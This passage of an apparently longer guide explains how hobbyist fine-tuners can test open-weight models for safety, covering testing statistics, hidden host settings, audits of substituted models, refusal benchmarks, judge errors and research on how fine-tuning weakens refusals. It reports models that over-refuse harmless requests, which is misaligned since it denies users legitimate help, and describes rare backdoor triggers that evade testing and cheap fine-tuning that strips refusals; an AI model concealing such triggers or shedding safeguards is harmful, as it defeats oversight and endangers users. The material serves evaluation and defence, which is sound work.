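effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 testers and r = 0.5, the effective number of testers is 50 / 25.5, or about 2. With r = 0.1, it is about 8.5. Adding testers helps little because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 when r = 0.5. The value of 0.5 is assumed for illustration, not measured in a real community.

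Some correlation is likely because members of one server may copy their prompts from the same tutorial, write only in English, and read each other's verdicts before forming their own. If they all want uncensored answers, none of them will report a missing refusal as a fault. A group can reduce these shared errors by having members choose their own prompts and write down their results before discussing them. By the same formula, three people with independent errors would provide more evidence than 30 people whose errors had a correlation of 0.5.

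## Prompting a hosted model before using it

Many models run on a server where anyone can try them through a demo page or an API, an interface that lets a program send requests. Fine-tuners can test these models before downloading them. They enter some ordinary prompts and some worrying ones, compare the answers or pictures from a few models, and keep the model that behaves best. P10 chose among other creators' image models this way. The test takes minutes and needs no graphics card. Any malicious code in the model's files would run on the host's machine rather than the tester's.

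A short test works well for faults that are frequent and easy to see. Two of the creators Kang and colleagues interviewed complained that picture collections for fine-tuning, such as those of Japanese anime characters, exaggerate women's breasts and hips. A model trained on such pictures will probably sexualise women even when the prompt is neutral. If one in five generated pictures has this fault, 20 prompts have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of producing at least one example. If only one in a hundred has it, the chance falls to 18%.

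Harmless prompts matter as much as harmful ones in testing a language model. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that a model may refuse harmless requests and still comply with harmful ones. Llama models tended to refuse too much, while DeepSeek and Qwen models were more helpful but complied with more harmful requests. The models often refused even benign prompts about prominent racial and religious groups, but protected disabled people much less well. Someone who tests a model only with racist prompts could easily think it safer than it is.

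### What a run of clean answers proves

Suppose that a model fails on an unknown fraction p of prompts, and that a tester tries n independent prompts without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

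| Prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1,500 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Reading the answers to 200 prompts takes a long evening, and even if none of them is a failure, the model could still fail as often as 150 times in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far below that limit, or zero. If one of the 200 prompts produces a failure, the limit rises to about 2.4%.

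The rule assumes that the prompts are independent, so 20 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 20 different questions. Making 20 pictures from one prompt gives a fair idea of how the model handles that prompt, but hardly any of how it handles others.

The limit also applies only to prompts drawn from the same kind of use. Someone who tests 200 portrait prompts has a limit for portraits, and the model may behave differently when users ask for beach scenes. Testers usually make up their prompts, so their list isn't a random sample. A list full of provocative requests may make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use and still omit a subject on which the model behaves badly.

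A tester can also overlook failures. If they notice only half of the bad answers, the upper limit on the failure rate after 200 apparently clean prompts doubles from 1.5% to 3%. This matters most for language models, whose bad answers are easier to miss than bad pictures.

Comparing several models and keeping the best can also mislead a tester, because the best result may be due to luck. If ten models all fail on 5% of prompts, each has a 36% chance of getting through 20 prompts without a failure, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 99%. The tester would pick that model and believe it is safer than the others, although all ten have the same failure rate. Testing the chosen model on new prompts gives a fairer estimate of its failure rate.

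Large differences between models are still easy to find. If one candidate fails on five of 20 prompts and another fails on none, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 5% of the time between models with the same underlying failure rate.

### Why a rare trigger escapes

A backdoor can depend on a phrase that nobody would type by accident. Suppose the trigger is a specific pair of tokens, or text fragments, and that the model's vocabulary contains 100,000 of them. If a tester typed tokens at random, the chance of the pair starting at any given position would be

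(1/100,000) × (1/100,000) = 1/10,000,000,000

or one in 10 billion. A test with 200 prompts of 50 tokens each has about 10,000 positions, so the chance of hitting the trigger anywhere is about one in a million.

People don't type random tokens, so the real odds depend on the phrase. Two common words that often occur together would turn up much sooner, and a meaningless string might never turn up. If the trigger is a year or a popular subject, a tester who varies dates and subjects could well set it off, but would also have to recognise the resulting behaviour as a fault.

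A low failure rate is also less reassuring for a backdoor than for an ordinary fault, because a person who knows the trigger can use it every time, while an ordinary fault occurs only as often as users happen to provoke it.

### What the host adds to the model

Prompting a hosted model tests the whole hosted system, but a fine-tuner downloads only the model. The host may add a hidden system prompt to every request. If that prompt forbids sexual content, the model may behave well on the demo page and differently once someone runs it without the prompt. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, reports that open-weight models on the site initially ran without system prompts, while company models typically had default instructions. One model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably with the others.

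Hosts can also run filters that check the prompt before it reaches the model or the output before the user sees it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the service returns an error message or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it cannot help. The commercial models it tested had strong protections, but none of the open models showed signs of a working safety filter.

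Image generators of the Stable Diffusion type turn every prompt into a picture and cannot write a refusal, so an error message or a blank picture usually means that a filter outside the weights intervened. Filters are harder to detect with language models because a host can return a prewritten refusal that looks like the model's own. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how leading models respond to biological research prompts, found that almost all of Anthropic's refusals fell under a single policy code. It attributes them to the route by which users reach the models rather than to the weights. Nobody can download those models, but a company could place the same kind of filter in front of an open one.

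The prompt template, which is less visible, marks where each message begins and ends. The serving software must put the same markers around a user's text that the model saw in its chat training. Publishers sometimes correct a template after release. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of the widely used serving program vLLM, recommends only copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with corrected templates, because the older templates interfered with the model's use of external tools. An incorrect template could plausibly weaken refusals too, since the model learned to refuse in conversations with the correct markers.

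Sampling settings also change what a tester sees. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the host's settings determine how often unlikely tokens appear. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traced a significant portion of the problems it investigated to incorrect settings. After making its own API enforce the correct ones, it found that results from other companies' servers still often differed from its own. Image demos have comparable settings, including a negative prompt, which lists things the picture should not contain. A hidden negative prompt containing "nudity" would make an image model look safer than it is.

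Many hosts run quantised copies because they cost less. The operators of the French site try to avoid heavily quantised models, but warn that some providers may use them without saying so. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Six had labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8" (a format that stores each number in eight bits). These six averaged 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another than the 13 versions at higher precision. General-knowledge tests showed no difference, so somebody asking a few factual questions would not have noticed the gap. The study measured the quality of answers, not their safety. It also gives two figures for the largest gap on the harder mathematics test, 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. All three researchers list both a company and a university as affiliations.

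Even without any modification, a tester may try one model and download another with nearly the same name. Li, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that catalogues often use one label for a family of models, its named variants and the exact weights. In their sample from a commercial service in late 2025, 24 of the 29 providers offered at least one DeepSeek model. A family can include an instruction-following version, a "thinking" version that writes out its reasoning first, and several dated releases. Results for one variant may not hold for another, so a fine-tuner needs to match the full version name.

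### Audits of what providers serve

Researchers have developed tests for whether a hosted model behaves like the weights it supposedly runs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected completions from an API and from a reference copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings, and compared the two sets. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so they looked for a difference between the overall patterns of answers. They measured it with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

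MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are completions from the reference copy, y and y′ are completions from the API, and E is the average over many pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If both sources run the same model, completions from different sources should match as often as completions from the same source, and the result will be close to zero. To see how large the value gets by chance, the researchers recalculated it many times with both samples drawn from the reference model.

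The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, it detected quantised and watermarked versions with a median success rate of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much less sensitive to a small reduction in precision, from 32 bits to 16.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed detectably from the weights Meta had released, including all of Perplexity's. That company's copy of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model, did. All of Together AI's versions passed. The researchers disclosed that Liang, a co-author, had co-founded Together AI, and they said they had not shared the results with the company before publication. At the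 time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter a model's output.

These figures describe services as they were two years ago. The test also detects differences without identifying their cause or showing whether they make a model more harmful. It is a little awkward for fine-tuners because it requires completions from the reference weights, and anyone who can run those weights could test their safety directly instead of investigating the API.

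Some substitutions are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised copy, using 10,000 samples from each. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because a hidden system prompt could make a Google or Mistral model claim to be Meta's Llama.

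Cai and colleagues also tried the model equality test on providers that send only some requests to a cheaper copy. When a quantised copy handled 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance. For smaller models, its success rates were below 20% even when the copy handled every request. This is much worse than the median from 2024, and smaller models are the easiest for hobbyists to run and train.

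A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so testers have good reason to write some prompts of their own. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. The strongest method they found compares the token probabilities the API reports with those from a reference copy, but many providers don't report these probabilities. Special hardware can certify which weights a server is running, but only if the provider agrees to use it.

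Newer methods are designed to handle mixed traffic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that uses only the returned text. A small pilot first estimates how many queries the audit will need, and the main test then estimates the fraction of requests that went to another model.

Resellers have even less oversight than ordinary hosts. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where their answers come from. They tested 24 model endpoints from three services using fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Eleven failed the test, and another three differed substantially from the official version. One endpoint sold as DeepSeek's chat model looked more like Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model from Google. The method was right 96% of the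 time in a controlled trial with known models, so some identifications may be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also used known techniques for getting around refusals and scored the harmfulness of the output from 0 to 1. With one technique, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. With another, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official version 0.02. Most of these models are closed and can't be downloaded for fine-tuning. The results are still useful to fine-tuners because they show that a resold version can look either safer or less safe than the official one, so a tester can't correct for an unknown host by assuming that it always makes a model look safer.

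### Models that only continue text

A model that has only been pre-trained needs different prompts. It may respond to a question about how to treat a burn with more questions, because its training data includes many exam papers and forum pages where one question follows another. Nobody has trained it to refuse, so getting an answer to a dangerous question doesn't show whether the model was made carefully.

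Testers can instead give the model the opening of a document and let it continue. For a story-writing project, they could write the first few lines of 50 stories, generate several continuations of each, and count how many turn abusive or sexual when the opening didn't call for it. To see how the model answers questions, they can put two or three sample questions and answers before the real question, and the model will usually follow the pattern. They should turn off any chat template and check that the host isn't serving the chat-trained version under a similar name.

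These tests show tendencies the model picked up from its training text. The examples the fine-tuner adds will strongly affect how the finished model responds to harmful requests, so the tester will have to check those responses again after training.

People prompt both original image models and their derivatives by describing the picture they want, so image models don't need this change of method. But some derivatives respond best to captions in a particular style, such as lists of tags. A tester who uses plain sentences on every model may mistake poor prompting for a difference between models.

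### Running the exact file

A tester who doubts a host can download the model and run it locally. The tester then decides whether to use a system prompt or filters, and no provider can substitute another model. The file also stays the same, while a host can change its service at any time. Running the model locally removes the most serious problem with hosted tests, and anyone who intends to fine-tune a model has to download it anyway. However, downloading brings back the risk of malicious code, so the tester should load only file formats that store numbers rather than code.

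However, the result of a local test depends on the program that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared several of these programs and found accuracy differences that often exceeded a few percentage points. With Ollama, a popular program for home use, a small DeepSeek reasoning model's answers to science questions were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than with the reference program. Such a large difference in length could easily change the result of a safety test.

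Default settings cause much of the variation in a model's test scores between the programs used to run it. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) measured a variance of 0.00074 in scores on the same test from the software alone, and 0.00190 when each program used its own defaults. If scores run from 0 to 1, those are standard deviations of about 2.7 and 4.4 percentage points. Testers can avoid much of this variation by setting the sampling options themselves.

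Comparisons between models are more reliable than exact scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, the ranking of models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of program and test, mostly because the models' scores were far apart. A fine-tuner can reasonably trust a large difference between two candidates if both ran with the same program and settings. If they ran on different hosts, the difference could come from either the models or the hosts.

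Memory is the other constraint. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus the memory it needs while running. Many hobbyists therefore test a quantised (compressed) copy, which may come from someone other than the model's publisher. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared copies of Llama-3.2-1B from two suppliers. Even at 16 bits, only 63 of the copies' 429 word definitions were identical. The study covers one very small model and didn't measure safety, but it recommends testing the specific file rather than relying on results for the model in general.

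A fine-tuner who tests a 4-bit copy of a model and then trains the full-precision weights has not tested the weights they build on. They can rent a large graphics card for an hour or two to test the full-precision model instead. If they plan to publish quantised copies of the finished model, they should test those too, since an attacker can hide behaviour that appears only after quantisation.

Running the model locally doesn't change the statistics. If 200 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and a two-token trigger is just as unlikely to come up. Running locally does make larger tests easier, because a program can generate thousands of answers overnight. A tester can't read them all, so someone has to choose the prompts and a scoring rule in advance, and most people take both from published safety benchmarks.

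## Safety benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning

A safety benchmark supplies both the prompts and the scoring rule. The tester runs a fixed list of prompts through the model and saves the answers, and a judge labels each answer safe or unsafe. Human judges are slow and expensive, so most testers use a second language model. The result is usually a percentage:

unsafe rate = answers judged unsafe / number of prompts

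Some benchmarks report the share of safe answers and others the share of unsafe ones, so readers have to check whether a high score is good or bad. They also have to check the judge's criteria. An answer that explains the dangers of a request in general terms may count as a failure if the judge requires a refusal, but as safe if the judge checks only for harmful content.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions in English, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk. They cover hate speech, help with crimes, sensitive topics such as fake news, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. The score is the share of instructions that the tested model fulfils, as judged by a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 2,640 human-labelled examples. The judge's agreement with human labels was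 81% on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance.

HEx-PHI is smaller, with 330 harmful instructions. Its developers based the 11 categories on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies and wrote or collected 30 prompts for each category. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) ran it on four chat-trained models for *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to 94% of the prompts and Mistral 7B to 55%. Llama's result was much lower in one category, tailored financial advice, where 20 of its 30 answers were safe. A fine-tuner building a storytelling model may not care about financial advice, and could reasonably look at the other ten categories instead of the total.

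A widely used benchmark for image models is Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023). It contains 4,703 prompts from users of image generators. The prompts tend to produce sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing pictures, though many of them contain no explicit wording. The tester generates several pictures for each prompt, and image classifiers, including a nudity detector, label them. In the original test, roughly 39% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were inappropriate. These models cannot write refusals, so the score depends on what the pictures contain.

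### Leaderboards

Hobbyists often find benchmark scores on leaderboards, the best known of which measure ability or popularity. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in 2025, used tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Chatbot Arena asks visitors to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A high rank on either is not evidence that a model handles harmful requests well.

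Some leaderboards rank models higher if they refuse less. The Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard, a community project on Hugging Face, tests models' knowledge of sensitive subjects and also scores their willingness to answer. Its maker keeps the questions private so that nobody can train on them. Because an abliterated model rarely refuses, it can rank near the top of this leaderboard and near the bottom of a refusal benchmark. Fine-tuners who want an uncensored model will find the ranking useful, but other people may mistake it for a general measure of quality.

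A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. Testers can check for this with XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. A useful base model should refuse the unsafe prompts and answer the harmless ones.

### When a difference is only chance

Suppose that two base models each answer the same 400 prompts, and that one gives unsafe answers to 5% and the other to 7%. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from using a limited number of prompts. For a difference between two rates it is

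SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With these figures,

SE = √(0.05 × 0.95/400 + 0.07 × 0.93/400) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the observed difference, so it runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points. Since that range includes zero, the scores do not show which model is safer. With about 1,100 prompts, a difference of 2 points would just fall outside the range of chance. A tester who wanted an 80% probability of detecting a true difference of that size would need about 2,200.

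In published results on HEx-PHI, Llama 3 8B scored 93.9% (310 safe answers out of 330) and Gemma 7B scored 92.1% (304). The gap of 1.8 points is smaller than its standard error of 2 points, so Llama's first place is weak evidence that it is safer than Gemma. The gap between either model and Mistral is far too large to be due to chance.

Scores for individual categories are even less precise. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so one changed answer moves a category's score by 10 points. If a category has no failures, the 3/n rule applies as it does to a home-made test, and the exact calculation for ten prompts puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 26%.

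Comparing the models' answers prompt by prompt is more sensitive than comparing their totals. In the example with 400 prompts, the models failed 20 and 28 times. If both models failed on the same 18 prompts, the first failed alone on two others and the second failed alone on ten. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Leaderboards rarely publish the answers, but fine-tuners who run the benchmark themselves have them.

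### Contaminated tests, mistaken judges and chosen results

Adding prompts to a benchmark does not help if the model has already trained on them. Benchmark prompts are usually public, and developers may include them in training data by accident or on purpose. A model could then learn to refuse the 440 instructions in SORRY-Bench without becoming safer on other requests.

The clearest measurements of test questions leaking into training data come from tests of ability. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8k, a popular public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families showed signs of overfitting to the old ones. Safety prompts could leak into training data in the same way, but this study did not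 test for that.

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. Scale AI did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US government. The questions could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company tested roughly 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Hobbyists cannot run a secret test on their own models, but they can write new prompts on the same subjects as a public benchmark and see whether the model does much worse on them.

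A judge can make two kinds of mistake, missing unsafe answers and flagging safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is p, the judge catches a fraction s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of safe ones, the reported rate will be

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The reported unsafe rate is then about 9.3%, and more than half of the flagged answers are safe. The judge also distorts a comparison between two models if it makes more mistakes with one model's style than with the other's.

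Fine-tuning can make a model less coherent, and a safety benchmark can count its incoherent replies as unsafe. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained a Qwen model with about 4 billion weights on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. The model then often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3, the safety judge, flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, and the unsafe rate rose from 27% to 49%.

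A judge can also correctly detect that a model complied but misjudge how harmful the reply is. One prompt in SORRY-Bench is a request for insults to use on a relative with different politics. A Llama model that Fraser and colleagues had trained replied with a mild remark about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled. A Mistral model replied with a list of obscene insults and got the same label. Google's Perspective API, which estimates how toxic readers would find a text, scored the first reply 0.04 and the second 0.90.

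Publishers can mislead without falsifying anything if they run many tests and report only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies choose which scores to make public, though its operators disputed parts of the analysis. Chatbot Arena measures preference, but the same method would work for safety. Fraser and colleagues trained copies of Llama with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, the share of unsafe requests that a copy fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Someone who trained several copies could publish only the lowest figure.

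### Government evaluations of open models

The US government also tests some open models, through a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre published most of its reports as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's most recent full report on an open model appears to be *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CAISI described the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

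Later that month the centre and the UK's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. It scored 32% on a test of developing software attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated company network it completed an average of 17 of an attack's 32 steps, and it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. The two organisations warned that their estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain than for other models because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

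These reports mainly cover what a model can do. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes one such assessment. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports NIST's view that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was about four months behind leading US systems on cyber tasks. A fine-tuner learns almost nothing from such a lag about whether a base model will abuse its users. The comparisons aren't safety rankings either, because for Kimi K3 the evaluators switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities.

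The finding on Kimi K3's safeguards is more useful to someone choosing a base model, since it shows the model would attempt offensive tasks before anyone fine-tuned it. But the reports cover only a few prominent releases from large companies. People who start from a small model or another hobbyist's merge are unlikely to find a government evaluation of it.

Future coverage is uncertain. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, however, the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI, and "uplift" means the extra help a system gives its user. The centre's official duties also include looking for backdoors in systems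 from rival countries.

### Refusal scores for models that never learned to refuse

A poor refusal score means little for a model that has only been pre-trained, because it never learned to refuse. The score may depend mostly on whether the model happens to continue the prompt with an answer, another question or something irrelevant.

*Safety Direction Adapter*, a study from November 2026, reports scores for two versions of the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The pre-trained-only version scored 17.5 points lower on safety and 34.5 points lower on resistance to cyber misuse than Meta's instruction-following version. Because both versions come from the same pre-training, these gaps show how much later training contributes. A careful developer who filtered the training data thoroughly could therefore release a pre-trained-only model with refusal scores about as bad as those of a careless developer's.

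The score can also make a model look safer than it is. A weak model that rambles in response to a request for malware has not given useful help, so the judge may correctly record that it did not comply. If the fine-tuner then trains it to answer questions properly, it will start giving harmful answers that it could not produce before. A refusal benchmark is therefore useful only after chat training.

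### How ordinary fine-tuning changes the score

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues published an experiment that year and later summarised it in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 for the OpenAI model. Both models then complied with most harmful requests, including requests for things not in the examples. Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, but less so.

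This result raised a problem for anyone who publishes weights, because testing the released model does not cover what others may turn it into. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published by OpenAI in August 2025, describes one response. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, the company fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and tested it. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. The exercise addressed what a malicious expert could achieve, so it does not show whether a model stays safe when a hobbyist trains it on recipes or dialogue.

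#### Two small models and two ordinary datasets

Fraser and colleagues studied harmless fine-tuning of the kind a hobbyist might do. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different random seeds, saving a copy after each of five passes through the data. Including a further experiment on answers that the Llama model had written itself, they produced 150 fine-tuned versions.

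Each of the four combinations fulfilled substantially more of SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests than the model it started from. Further passes either raised this rate further or left it at the higher level. The same version could also give different results on different days. When asked to insult Asian students, a Llama model criticised the user for being xenophobic in one run and produced racist abuse in another. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.7, which lets a model choose less likely words.

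Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, the model being fine-tuned. Training on these answers raised the harmfulness score much less than training on the originals, and with the Dolly questions the score fell after one pass. The training procedure was the same, so the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers probably caused most of the loss of safety.

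The size of the loss is hard to interpret because it is unclear which models the researchers started from. The paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned, but it links to the pre-trained-only releases. If the researchers used those, the models had little refusal training to lose, and part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer questions.

#### Four fine-tuning methods compared

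Taraghi and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B models that had definitely been trained for chat. They fine-tuned them on two filtered collections of conversations, using four methods that train only a small number of new weights. LoRA and a related method, IA³, adjust calculations inside the model. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning instead learn a string of numbers that acts like an invisible prompt.

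The researchers trained 264 versions, then excluded ten that crashed and 19 whose conversation had become much worse. On HEx-PHI, the remaining 235 were on average 2.6 points less safe than their base models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some versions became much safer and others much less safe. LoRA and IA³ generally preserved safety or slightly improved it, while the two invisible-prompt methods tended to reduce it. Results also varied much more with P-tuning (standard deviation 10.9 points) than with IA³ (3.1 points). The LoRA results are fairly good news for hobbyists, since nearly all the public add-ons that the researchers found on Hugging Face used LoRA.

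The training data may explain why these results are milder than Fraser and colleagues'. ChatGPT generated the conversations in one of the two collections, so the answers may have carried over some of its caution. Taraghi and colleagues also trained the same models on programming tasks in a smaller experiment with 96 more versions. Overall safety fell there too, but in matched comparisons they found no significant difference between training on programming and training on conversation.

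#### Conclusions that depend on the test

Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked whether the choice of safety test could change the result. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen chat models with LoRA and assembled 1,840 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two parts of the BeaverTails collection. They also measured how well each model learned its new task, because a hobbyist would normally keep the version that performs best. The table gives the percentage of answers from the best-performing versions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe.

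| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat model as released) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

A base model's safety score does not carry over to its fine-tuned versions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B had almost three times the unsafe rate of Llama 3.2 1B, but after both were fine-tuned on school mathematics, Qwen had the lower rate. Someone who rejected Qwen for its original score would have ended up with the less safe model. Qwen's high figures for multiple-choice science come largely from the misjudged one-letter answers. Many of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

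The results also depended on the benchmark. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B scored as safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on one of the BeaverTails sets. Changing the judge could reverse a trend. As Llama 3.2 1B trained for longer on Alpaca, Llama Guard 3 often rated its answers as less harmful, while SORRY-Bench's judge classified more of them as complying with the request. Both could be correct, since a model can respond to more requests and still give less dangerous answers.

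The two Canadian studies disagree about the effect of longer training. In the 2025 experiments, the damage to safety grew or stayed the same as training continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and recovered later, but they could not explain the recovery. Until someone does, fine-tuners can't assume that shorter or longer runs are safer.

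#### Models that strangers had already fine-tuned

The experiments described so far used models that the researchers trained themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* tested 14 small models from Hugging Face: the chat models Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, 11 public derivatives of them, and the pre-trained-only version of the Llama model. The study took its prompts from 15 public benchmarks, and three language models judged the answers by majority vote. It scored safety, cyber misuse, refusal of harmless requests and general ability separately.

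The paper reports an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that figure counts the pre-trained-only model as a fine-tune. Without that model, the average loss for the seven actual derivatives is about 3.1 points. One lost 14 points and another gained 6. An abliterated version lost only 1.9 points, which is surprising because abliteration is intended to remove refusals. The original model is very small and may already have failed many of the prompts, which included known tricks for getting around refusals.

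The four Qwen derivatives were on average slightly safer than the original, but they refused many more harmless requests, and their average score on those requests fell by 20 points. A version trained to call external software gained 18 points on safety and lost 30 on harmless requests. Someone who looked only at its safety score would consider it a great improvement, even though its users would struggle to get help with ordinary questions.

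General ability fell by more than 9 points on average in both groups. The researchers chose relatively well-documented derivatives with a variety of purposes, including some that were intentionally unsafe, so these averages do not describe a typical model on Hugging Face. The amount of damage varied greatly among derivatives of the same parent, so a parent's published score is a poor guide to how a particular derivative will score, even when the derivative's model card names the parent correctly.

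### Base models that keep more of their safety training

Some base models held up better than others. In Taraghi and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B changed least across fine-tuning methods, and Qwen2.5 7B improved slightly on average. Gemma 7B was the only model whose average safety fell significantly, although it had started almost level with Llama. Mistral 7B varied most, with gains under LoRA and IA³ and its largest losses under P-tuning. Its publisher had released it without safety-specific training, so it had plenty of room to improve.

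A model can improve after fine-tuning and still be less safe than others. Qwen2.5 began at 84% and Mistral at 55%, so after a modest improvement either would still score below an unchanged Llama at 94%. Fine-tuners should compare the final scores as well as the changes.

Nobody has established why Gemma lost more. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that the parts of its network most involved in safety lie in the first and last layers, where fine-tuning may disturb them more easily. They took this hypothesis from earlier research and did not test it. All four models are a few generations old, and a newer Gemma was trained differently and may behave differently. The spread within the small Qwen3 group shows that the family name alone is a weak basis for choosing a model.

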